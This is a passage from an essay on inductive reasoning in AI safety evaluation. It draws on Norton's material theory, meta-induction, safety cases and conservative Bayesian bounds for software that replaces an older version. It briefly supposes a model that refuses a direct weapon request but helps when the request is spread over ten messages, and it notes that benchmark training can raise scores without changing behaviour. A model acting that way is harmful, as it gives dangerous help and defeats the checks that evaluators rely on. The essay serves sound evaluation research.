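Norton accepts that such a network contains circles but argues that only some are harmful. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a psychic looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. This test is worthless because almost any method can pass a test that relies on the method itself. Even the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened would pass. It has usually failed, so the rule implies that it will succeed next time. Joule's experiments were different because they could have given results that conflicted with the law.

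This reply answers the claim that every warranting fact needs a more general one to support it. It is a weaker answer to someone who extends Hume's doubt to the whole network of facts, since the conservation of energy could still fail tomorrow. Elliott Sober, who also thought that inductive inferences depend on background theories rather than inductive rules, concluded that Hume's scepticism still stands although his argument for it fails. Norton thinks Sober went wrong by assuming a hierarchy of support. He adds that no single thing justifies all induction, just as no single part of an organism makes it alive. This describes well how scientists justify their claims, but a sceptic could agree with it and still doubt those claims.

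Norton's reply is harder to apply to AI testing because it relies on mature sciences, where the network is large. He grants that in a new science some hypotheses still lack support. Suppose a developer says that two models will behave alike because it trained them in much the same way, and that the remaining differences in training don't matter because the models got similar scores. Each claim rests on the other, and neither has independent support. Experiments that change one training step at a time would help, as would tests by outsiders on different tasks.

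Kelly also objected that some inductions seem rational even when people know no relevant local facts, a challenge that *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes as the natural one. Norton distinguishes here between an inference being good and someone knowing that it is good. A developer's guess about a new model may have a warrant that nobody has discovered, but the developer can't cite that warrant to a regulator.

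### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can agree that bismuth differs from wax and express the difference in their priors and likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose a chemist is 95% confident that all samples of bismuth share one melting point, and 1% confident of the same about wax. The chemist then finds that two samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, and so do two samples of wax. Assume that such a match has a 10% chance if samples of a substance can differ. By Bayes's theorem, the chemist should now be 99.5% confident about bismuth but only 9% confident about wax, which fits the opposite conclusions that Norton's example requires.

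Norton agrees that the method works in cases like this, but he objects that it yields very little until someone supplies the numbers, and that whoever supplies them is building a small inductive logic for one domain. The 95% is reasonable because of what chemists know about elements. A Bayesian can grant this and reply that the theorem is still needed to combine that knowledge with the new evidence.

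The remaining disagreement is about whether probability applies everywhere. One of Norton's counterexamples comes from steady-state cosmology, a theory in which hydrogen atoms appear at random throughout infinite space. Equal volumes should be equally likely to contain the next atom, and their probabilities should add up to one. But if infinitely many equal volumes each have the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the usual axioms make the total zero. John Earman, a philosopher of physics and former colleague of Norton's, complained that Norton's book undervalues the Bayesian account. Norton called this a fair rebuke and said he objects only to treating Bayesian analysis as the default for every subject.

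Infinite space matters little to evaluators, who deal with finite numbers of models and tasks. Norton's demand that people say which facts support their probabilities matters more. In the example of twelve models that all failed a task, the evaluator began with even odds between steady progress and no progress, and nothing about how the developer trained the models supported those odds. A careful Bayesian would also object to those odds.

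### Meta-induction

Schurz and Thorn (2020), in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, accept that reliable rules for object-induction, the prediction of events, are local. They defend a universal method for meta-induction, which is choosing among prediction methods according to how well each has done so far. Sterkenburg describes the proposal as a refinement of Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction is worth using because it will work if any method can. The refinement uses results from machine learning about how to combine the advice of several experts.

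In each round, several methods predict a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist averages their predictions, giving more weight to methods with smaller past errors, and adjusts the weights once the outcome is known. For N methods, T rounds and a suitable measure of error between 0 and 1, a standard result says that the weights can be set so that the average error exceeds that of the best method by at most

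√(ln N / 2T).

This bound shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, and it holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. But it only compares the meta-inductivist with the available methods, so if they are all bad, it doesn't guarantee that the meta-inductivist will predict well.

The bound is also weak for short records. With four methods, the extra error is at most 0.026 over 1,000 rounds, but it could be as high as 0.24 over twelve model generations. That is large, since a forecaster who always said 50% would have an average error of only 0.5.

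Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, adds a second step: because object-induction has had the best record so far, meta-induction supports using it. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification carries over from one level to the other. Bakshi (2025) also criticises this step in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*.

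Goodman's riddle shows why the step matters for AI. Suppose one method always predicts that a model will fail a dangerous task, and another predicts failure for twelve generations and success from the thirteenth on. After twelve failures, both methods have perfect records. If they started with equal weights, the meta-inductivist gives the thirteenth model a 50% chance of success. The theorem still holds, because the weights will shift once the thirteenth model has tried the task, but by then the developer will have trained it.

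Schurz and Thorn also argue that the material theory cannot answer Hume, because the facts it relies on must become more and more general until the justification becomes circular. Norton replies that Schurz and Thorn constructed this sequence themselves, and that support in real sciences has no such hierarchy. He considers Reichenbach's argument the best of the other solutions to Hume's problem, but compares anyone who relies on it to a drowning man clutching at straws.

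### The extrapolator's circle

If Norton is right, an evaluator needs a fact that connects the tested model with the untested one. Finding it may require studying the untested model, which is what the evaluator hoped to avoid. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with one of Steel's main examples, aflatoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that effect in mice. Researchers cannot ethically dose people to find out which animal humans resemble, and if they could, they would no longer need the animals.

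One response is to assume that the animal and the human are alike unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least. Steel instead proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the stages between cause and effect in the animal, identify those where humans are likely to differ in a way that matters, and compare only those. Comparing a late stage can be especially useful, because differences at earlier stages may show up there.

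The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rat livers, a product of the poison then binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without running the whole process in a person.

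This avoids the circle only if researchers already know where important differences are likely to arise. For aflatoxins, they knew from studying other compounds that the way a body processes a compound often affects whether it causes cancer. On Norton's account, this is the kind of fact that warrants an induction.

An evaluator could divide a computer break-in into finding a flaw, writing the attack code, and correcting the code when it fails. If the developer has mainly changed how the new model writes code, the evaluator could compare it with the earlier model at the code-writing stage, using a harmless practice program. The result would help justify or rule out the assumption in Pearl and Bareinboim's method that both models respond to the same causes in the same way.

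But the new model might break in by another route, such as guessing a password, which a comparison of the old stages would miss. Such a route could refute the claim that the new model can do no more than the old one, though not the claim that it can do at least as much. The method also cannot be used on a model that the developer has not trained yet, because it requires examining the model.

### When developers keep changing what evaluators study

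On a more sweeping view, induction about AI fails because AI systems don't stay the same. Someone who counts white swans in a park can generalise because swans do not evolve during the count, and astronomers can study the planets for centuries without the solar system being redesigned. But AI developers deliberately change their models and scaffolding, so earlier and later systems are not, on this view, the same kind of thing. Safety findings would therefore hold only for a limited time, which may shorten if AI systems do more of the work of changing their successors.

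Steel's book gives an example of how acting on a system can make predictions about it wrong. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, which reduced the earnings of poorer villagers. A forecast that assumed unchanged relations between landowners and labourers would have been wrong. Testing can have a similar effect on AI models, since a developer who sees a model fail a test may train the next one to pass it.

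Induction can work even when the things studied change. Astronomers can predict where planets will be because the laws of their motion stay the same. One reply to the swan argument is that the regularity may lie in how developers make models. A foundry that keeps to one process can predict the strength of steel it has not cast yet. Similarly, if a developer keeps to one training method, its earlier models may be good evidence about the next.

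Whether this reply works depends on how steady the method is, which outsiders often can't see. The swan argument is a good reason to recheck a warranting fact for each new model, though it does not show that induction about AI is impossible. Chemists rarely need to recheck such facts for each new sample of bismuth.

### Facts that might connect one model with the next

The table lists three candidates. Loss, in the second row, is a measure of a model's errors in predicting text.

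| Candidate fact | Inference it could support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the same training recipe | The new model will behave much like the old one | A change in the data or in later training |
| Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up training | A larger model's loss will be close to a forecast | A change of method, or too large a jump in scale |
| Abilities rise and fall together across models | A model that is no better overall is no better at a dangerous task | Training aimed at one particular ability |

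Each fact supports only some conclusions. A forecaster cannot directly infer from a smooth relation between scale and loss whether a model can write attack code, and needs a further fact that connects this ability with loss. A model built with the same recipe as its predecessor may keep the predecessor's knowledge of chemistry but refuse different requests because of a small change in later training.

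Comparisons such as Anthropic's between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 rely on correlated abilities, and the correlation has to be very high to support a firm conclusion. Suppose overall capability and skill at a dangerous task have a correlation of 0.9 across models and follow a bell-shaped distribution. If two models have the same overall capability and their remaining differences are independent, the new one still has a 21% chance of being better at the task by more than half a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.99, the chance is 0.6%. Models trained with the same recipe probably share many strengths and weaknesses, which would lower both figures. Evidence of a shared recipe would therefore make the inference safer, but an evaluator would still need to check whether the developer had given the new model extra training on the dangerous task.

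## An updated chatbot whose earlier versions ran safely

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and some AI developers now write them too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. It illustrates inductive reasoning with a scenario in which two language models, Y and Z, ran safely in production for over a year. System X, an update of both, matches or beats them on safety benchmarks, so its developer infers that X is safe too.

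Lee and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate a kind of reasoning and don't claim that it would justify a release. Confidence in such an inference depends, in their view, on how well the tests represent real use and how much of it they cover. They are stricter when discussing updates directly. Because retraining and new tools can invalidate old evidence, they want the developer to show that it followed a formal process for making and reversing changes, that the new version did not do significantly worse on safety benchmarks, and that measurements during use stay within limits set in advance.

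"Not significantly worse" is a weak requirement, because a small test can miss a real decline. Suppose Y gives 5 unsafe answers to 500 prompts and X gives 10. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the results are compatible with the unsafe rate having risen by as much as 2.5 percentage points. For systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong, Lee and colleagues instead ask the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any decline is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. That would be a sensible requirement for X as well.

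### The argument link by link

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for checking arguments from test scores. He treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not of the test itself. Anyone who wants to use the scores writes out each step from score to conclusion, states the assumption behind it, and looks for evidence for and against that assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the method to machine learning, with a final step that narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

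The developer of X first infers from observed scores what X would score on similar prompts. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this inference: the test items are independent of the model, they are random draws from one fixed population, and there are enough of them. The inference fails if X's training data included the prompts or close copies of them. Many safety benchmarks also don't meet the second condition, because people write the prompts instead of drawing them at random from what users ask.

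The developer expects X to do well on prompts like these and infers that it tends to behave safely. This assumes that the result would hold on other relevant benchmarks, and that the benchmark covers what people mean by "safe". The inference would be mistaken if X refused a direct request for help with a weapon but helped a user who spread the request over ten messages.

Y and Z scored well and were used safely for a year, so the developer then expects a good score for X to mean safe use too. But if the developer trained X on examples much like the benchmark, that could raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. X might also be more capable. An unsafe answer from a model that knows more chemistry can do more harm, so the same rate of unsafe answers could carry a greater risk.

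The last assumption is that people will use X under conditions like those in which Y and Z were safe. New versions often come with new tools, so a chatbot that could only write text may now be able to send emails. Its users may change too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one model and one group of users may not hold for a different model or for people with less AI experience.

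Even if all these steps hold, the developer has to decide whether to release X. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, treat this decision as a separate inference, with conditions about costs and benefits, fairness to different groups, and side effects. For example, releasing every model that passes a benchmark could have the side effect of leading developers to train their models to pass it.

### When good links do not make a chain

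Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds points out that this takes for granted that the links form a chain. Two inferences can each have a warrant although the inference that combines them has none. If Warr(C) means that inference C has a warrant, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂, the principle is

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

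Reynolds turns this principle into a procedure called a projectibility audit, after Goodman's riddle. For each step, the auditor records the claim made about new cases and the evidence that supports it. To check whether two studies connect, the auditor compares the object studied, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever these differ, the developer needs separate evidence that the studies still connect.

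The scenario combines a year of people using the old versions with a benchmark run on the new version without users. It does not specify the details, but the table gives a natural reading.

| | Year of safe use | Benchmark results for X |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Y and Z, with the filters and monitoring around them | X, perhaps without filters |
| Cases | Whatever users asked | Prompts that test designers chose |
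| Conditions | Conversations of any length | Fixed instructions and settings |
| Outcome | Harm that someone noticed | Answers that a grader marked unsafe |
| Period | The past year | A short time before release |

On this reading, the two bodies of evidence differ in every respect. The difference in outcome is easy to overlook because "ran safely" could mean that the operator searched for harm and found little, or only that nobody complained. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and oversight after release.

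Y and Z took the benchmark too, so if their scores predicted safe use, X's score might as well. But both models were safe, so their record cannot show that a model with a lower score would have been less safe. To find out whether scores predict behaviour in use, the developer would need several models with different scores and different safety records. A million conversations with Y would give a precise estimate of Y's safety but would still cover only one model.

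The combined inference can fail even when the two studies match in all five respects. Suppose 2% of Y's answers are unsafe and a filter blocks 90% of those, so 0.2% of all answers are unsafe and reach users. In tests only 1% of X's answers are unsafe, and the developer predicts that 0.1% will get through. But X's unsafe answers may be harder to recognise. If the filter blocks only 60% of them, 0.4% get through, which is twice as many as before, although X did better on the benchmark. The correct calculation is

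P(unsafe answer reaches user | X) = P(unsafe answer | X) × P(filter misses it | unsafe answer, X),

and the developer used the filter's record with Y for the last term. Reynolds has a similar example in which lawyers catch 90% of the errors in AI drafts on average. They catch fewer of the errors made by the best systems, which tend to leave out an important case instead of inventing one.

Reynolds also cites a real example of a missing link. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because the tools retrieved their material from trusted databases. When researchers tested the tools of two large vendors, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The companies had inferred the answers' accuracy from how the tools worked, without evidence about the answers.

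Reynolds thinks developers do not need to start again with every update. They can often keep the prompts and scoring rules, and they need new evidence only for the steps the update affects. He also suggests running a new system alongside ordinary work without acting on its output. For X, this would mean collecting its answers to real requests while users still saw Y's. The results would be direct evidence about X and would largely replace the argument from benchmarks, although they could not show what users would do with X's answers.

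### Why a ranking may carry over when a score does not

The developer could also defend the original argument by using the benchmark only to rank X against Y. The year of use would show that Y was safe enough, and the benchmark would have to show that X is no worse than Y, so nobody would need to know what a score of 99% means in practice.

Scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test but the models' ranking held, which gives this defence some support. As Freiesleben and Zezulka report, Recht and colleagues made the new test set to find out whether years of reuse had led researchers to fit their models to the original images. Such fitting should have affected newer models at least as much as older ones, but the scores of the newer, more accurate models fell less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images. In another study, 16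 models trained on ImageNet kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks.

A plausible explanation is that the new images were harder for all the models in much the same way. On Norton's view, a fact like that would warrant carrying the ranking over, so the developer of X would need a similar fact about safety. A study by Jung and colleagues (2026), described by Reynolds, gives some reason to doubt that one exists. They gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people and then observed the models in matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the models' order on the questionnaires was the opposite of their order in the tasks. Safety benchmarks are also meant to measure what a model tends to do, so this result may be a better guide to them than ImageNet is.

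Rankings are also unreliable when models have similar scores. In a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, 160 teams submitted models, and all did poorly. When the organisers resampled the test data, the best model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time. If X beats Y by a fraction of a point, a different selection of prompts could easily reverse the order.

Even a reliable ranking does not show that a model is safe enough for new conditions. Suppose X gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests and Y to 2%, and that these rates rise to 10% and 15% once the models can browse the web. X is still safer, but an operator who cannot accept an unsafe-answer rate above 5% should not give either one a browser.

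### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. Three of the ten assumptions it lists concern existing models such as X. Evaluators assume that they have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that their test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that they have elicited the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing a model. They do not see how anyone could justify them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human had considered.

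The other seven entries concern future models, and would matter if X's developer wanted to claim that the next update will also be safe. Several involve precursor capabilities, the easier skills that should appear before harder ones.

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps possible for misuse, but not yet; infeasible for models acting alone |
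| Test tasks measure the precursors well | As difficult as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Nobody can justify this rigorously at present |
| Evaluators fully elicit the precursors | As difficult as for existing models |
| Precursors appear early enough for evaluators to stop development in time | Nobody can justify this robustly |
| Evaluators track everything that increases capability | Perhaps feasible, if developers report honestly |
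| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Track records do not exist yet |

Barnett and Thiergart do not claim the list is complete. It covers dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out an assumption the scenario depends on heavily, which is that X will behave as Y did.

Writing an assumption down does not make it true or provide evidence for it. Reynolds accepts that an evaluator can fill in every field of his audit and still rely on poor evidence. Lee and colleagues give a worked example that shows this problem, in which a government office replaces one of two human reviewers of tenders (companies' bids for contracts) with an AI model. On 200 synthetic tenders, a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans, and they concluded that the office could safely adopt the system. But two reviewers can agree on the wrong score, and real tenders may differ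 from synthetic ones. The written safety case makes these weaknesses easy to find.

A declaration is more useful if the developer makes it before seeing the results. Reynolds wants evaluators to decide in advance what would support a claim, what would defeat it and what would leave it unresolved, because a developer whose broad claim fails could otherwise keep narrowing it until it passes. A specific assumption also gives outsiders something to test. If the developer of X writes that the filter works as well on X as it did on Y, a reviewer can run the filter on a sample of X's unsafe answers. A good result would add warrant that the developer might never have looked for if it hadn't had to state the assumption.

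Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators stop development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. In their assessment, developers could not have justified several of the assumptions in 2024, so a strict regulator would have halted any project whose safety case depended on them. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to look for the missing evidence, but also a reason to overstate the evidence they have, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how independent the reviewers were.

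## Safety-critical software replaced by a version thought to be better

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked out mathematically how much can be concluded when, as with chatbot X, the argument is that the old version ran safely and the new one is at least as good. In a typical case, a nuclear power station's emergency shutdown system has worked for years without a failure, and the operator wants to replace it with a new system that does the same job in the same plant. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how much the old system's record can count in favour of the new one if the assessor believes, but is not certain, that the new one is no worse.

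Regulators already use informal versions of this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Littlewood and colleagues found no formal definition of such equivalence, so they wrote one.

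### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which a shutdown system must act, such as a reactor reaching a dangerous temperature. The system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a demand picked at random from those its environment produces. This probability depends on both the software and its environment. If the software mishandles one kind of demand, it will fail more often in a plant where that kind is common.

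Tests can establish a moderately low probability. Suppose an assessor starts, as Laplace did, by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the probability of failure is at most p is

1 − (1 − p)^(n+1).

For p = 0.001, this reaches 99% after 4,602 demands. Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many demands. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) mentions a claim of one failure in a billion demands for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. Supporting that figure with 99% confidence through testing alone would take about 4.6 billion demands, or 146 years at one demand per second.

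Such requirements are less excessive than they sound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical aircraft system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by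 any amount.

### A bound from two beliefs

Suppose the old system has handled 4,602 demands without a failure, so the assessor is 99% confident that its probability of failure is at most 0.001. Knowing that record, the assessor is also 90% confident that the new system's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's. If both beliefs are true, the new system meets the limit too. There is a 1% chance that the first is false and a 10% chance that the second is, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 11%. The assessor's confidence that the new system meets the limit should therefore be at least

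0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.89.

This holds however the two beliefs are related. Assuming that they are independent would raise the answer only to 89.1%.

The words "knowing that record" matter because a long record without failure is evidence that the old system is very good, which makes it harder for the new one to be no worse. An assessor who arrived at 90% before seeing the record would have to reconsider that figure.

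The assessor is 89% confident that the new system's probability of failure is at most 0.001, but has set no limit on how high it could be if that belief is wrong. The system might then fail on every demand, so the average probability of failure could be as high as 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.11.

### Taking the worst prior

Tests of the new system can rule out that it always fails. To combine the test results with the two beliefs by ordinary Bayesian updating, the assessor would need a prior distribution over every pair of values for the two systems, and hardly anyone could defend one.

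In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor reports the worst answer that any of them gives after accounting for the test results.

For the replacement problem, let

- p be the limit for the old system's probability of failure;
- α be the assessor's doubt that the old system meets it;
- c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one;
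- n be the number of demands the new system has handled without a failure.

Littlewood and colleagues assume that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If c is greater than α, let M = c − α, which is the 0.89 of the simple bound. Their theorem, slightly rearranged, states that the new system's expected probability of failure is at most

S = [M p(1 − p)^n + (1 − M) z(1 − z)^n] ÷ [M(1 − p)^n + (1 − M)(1 − z)^n],

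where z is the value between p and 1 that satisfies z = 1 − n(1 − S)/(n + 1).

The formula is a weighted average of two cases. With probability M, the old system meets the limit and the new one is no worse, so at worst the new system's probability of failure is exactly the limit, p. Otherwise its probability of failure is z. Before any tests the worst z is 1, but a system that always failed would not have passed a single test. After n passed tests, the worst z is one high enough to raise the average noticeably but low enough that the system could have passed all n by luck.

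The table uses p = 0.001 and α = 0.01. The figures for untested systems come from the theorem's simpler form for n = 0.

| Demands the new system has handled without failure | Bound S if c = 0.90 | Bound S if c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The old system's record helps most when the new one has had few tests. After ten demands without a failure, using Laplace's rule and ignoring the old system would give a 1/12 chance of failure, or about 8%, compared with the theorem's 0.5%.

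But the bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because clean tests can't rule out that the old system is exactly at the limit and the new one is exactly as good. One remedy is to state a further belief about the old system. Some shutdown software is simple enough that an assessor might be 50% confident that it contains no faults. If c is still 0.90, there is at least a 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 40% chance that both systems are perfect. The bound after 10,000 clean demands is then 0.000037.

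An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use their full distribution of belief about the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against this, because it looks cautious but can be too optimistic. In one of their examples, the old system's average probability of failure is about 0.001. After the new system handles 100,000 demands without failure, the conservative bound is 0.000026, but reusing the old distribution gives about 0.000009, roughly a third of that. Reusing the distribution assumes that if the old system was very bad, the new one may be just as bad, and tests quickly rule out very bad systems. The conservative prior replaces those cases with mediocre systems, which are much harder to rule out.

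### Beliefs that sound alike

Suppliers often argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its good record elsewhere shows it is fit for a new application. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this is too strict because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They extend the theory to "proven in use" arguments and to "globally at least equivalent" claims like the one in French railway law, covering changes to the system, its environment or both.

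One of their examples is a self-driving car that has driven many miles in one city without a fatality and is moving to another. The company wants 95% confidence that the car will cause at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in the second city, which is about the rate for human drivers. For each city, it is already 90% confident that the car meets a stricter target of one per ten billion miles. If the company ignored the car's record in the first city, it would need 75.5 million miles without a fatality in the second.

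Suppose two assessors word the company's belief about the second city differently. One is 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous there than in the first city. The other is 85.5% confident that this is true and that the car also meets the human standard in the first city. Someone might get 85.5% by treating the two beliefs as independent and taking 90% of 95%. If the car has covered 460 million miles in the first city without a fatality, the company needs about 17 million fatality-free miles in the second city under the first wording and about 92 million under the second, according to Salako and colleagues' formulas.

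The wordings differ in how probable they allow one bad case to be before any driving. In this case, the car is almost perfect in the first city but just misses the required standard in the second. The first wording allows a probability of at most 5%, and the second allows up to 10%. Good results in the first city can't be evidence against this case, because they are what we would expect if it were true.

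For the same reason, a very good record in the first city can increase the number of miles needed in the second. Under the first wording, if the car had covered ten billion miles in the first city without a fatality, it would need about 112 million in the second, more than if the company had ignored the first city. A car that only just met the strict target would probably have had a fatality by then, so the record makes the bad case more likely. Salako and colleagues accept that nobody believes a car gets worse in one city by being excellent in another, but none of the stated beliefs excludes it. An absurd worst case can show assessors which belief they forgot to state, but Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever wording gives the best result.

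### Several earlier products of one process

A developer may have built many similar systems that have all worked well. Zhao and colleagues treat each system as a random draw from everything the development process could produce, and ask what proportion of those possible systems are perfect.

In their simplest model, every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 demands on average. The assessor is initially 95% confident that at least 90% of products are perfect, and 90% confident that at least 99% are.

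| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Doubt that at least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Adding products helps much more here than lengthening the records, because each product is new evidence about the process, while an imperfect product would almost certainly have failed within 10,000 demands, so longer records add almost nothing. If imperfect products fail only once in a million demands, longer records also help. With 50 products, extending each record from 10,000 to a million failure-free demands lowers the doubt from 4.8% to 0.3%.

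The result is less encouraging when the assessor makes no assumption about how often imperfect products fail. In one example, clean records from ten products raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. The doubt rises because the stated beliefs allow for a process that makes nearly all its products reliable but too few of them perfect, and such a process would produce clean records. Zhao and colleagues had to add further beliefs, including an upper limit on how many imperfect products could pass the tests, before good evidence could reduce the doubt.

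A company with five generations of language models has few products by this standard. The generations also may not count as draws from one process, because the company probably changed its training method to improve each one.

### Where the "no worse" belief comes from

The value of c has to come from knowledge of what the engineers did. If they fixed a known fault, the assessor can look at how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. Better development methods also support the belief, but less directly, because they improve the typical product and this one may be an exception.

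Adding an independent safety monitor gives a stronger reason to believe the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. If the monitor can shut the reactor down by itself, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its probability of failure is no higher, whatever the old system's was. The main remaining doubt is whether adding the monitor introduced a design fault.

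On Norton's account, facts like these warrant the inference from the old system to the new one. The theorem gives the strength of that inference but cannot supply the belief itself. If c is no greater than α, the bound stays at 1 even after a million failure-free tests. Littlewood and colleagues say they know of no case where anyone has put a number on c in practice, and they chose the values in their examples only for illustration.

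A belief of this kind can look reasonable and still be false. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, if the assessor believes the environment is no more demanding. The inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket had worked well, and engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Ariane 5 turned out to make different demands on it, and the rocket's first flight, in 1996, failed.

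### What changes with language models

A replacement shutdown system does the same job as the old one, whereas developers usually release a new language model because it can do more. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, keeps the engineers' definition of reliability but lists reasons it is hard to apply to these models. The paper proposes a research programme, and nobody has yet tested its framework as a whole.

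A chatbot has no fixed set of demands. One demand might be a single prompt or a long conversation, and the assessor has to decide how to count a user who gives up halfway. Two requests with the same meaning can also get different results. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which differences in prompt format alone changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

"No worse" has no definite meaning unless the demands and their frequencies are agreed. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of programming questions and 2% of medical ones, and the new model on 1% and 4%. The new model fails less often overall (1.6%) if four-fifths of the questions are about programming, but more often (2.5%) if the questions are evenly divided. A developer could settle on a value for c only after specifying which users' questions it means.

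Those questions change, sometimes because the model has changed. People may bring harder problems to a model they have heard is better, so a developer's judgment that was correct for last year's requests could be wrong for next year's. This is the Ariane problem, except that here the new system helps change the conditions it operates in.

Counting clean demands is also harder. The theorem treats every test as independent, but requests from one user tend to resemble each other. Suppose 4,600 clean demands came from 50 users, 92 from each, and results from the same user had a correlation of 0.1. By a standard rough correction, they would be worth only about 455 independent demands, so the limit they support at 99% confidence would be about 0.01 instead of 0.001. Some demands may also have been wrongly counted as clean, because people overlook plausible wrong answers. Zhao reports a study of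 three model families in which models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

The strongest argument that a new version is no worse than the old one is that the change can only remove failures, as with an added safety monitor. New abilities undermine this argument because they can introduce new failures. For example, a model that has learned to use email can send a customer's details to the wrong person, and a comparison on the old model's tasks would miss this. Zhao notes that an assessor of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, has to examine their intermediate actions and side effects even when the final answer looks right.

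A developer also cannot get below the floor at p by claiming that the old system may have been perfect. That claim is plausible for a small program whose designers could check every part of it, but not for a language model known to make mistakes.

The engineers' method is more likely to work for a narrow service. Zhao gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about disputed bills and cannot change customers' accounts. Each dispute counts as one demand, and serious failures include giving wrong advice about a bill and disclosing private information. The operator requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Tests put the failure rate at an estimated 1.8%, but with an upper limit of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the chatbot. If the operator already had an accepted version, it could test both versions on the same sample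 of recorded disputes and use the results to justify a value for c. It would have to repeat the comparison after any important change to the model, the documents it consults or the customers it serves.

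## Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller training runs

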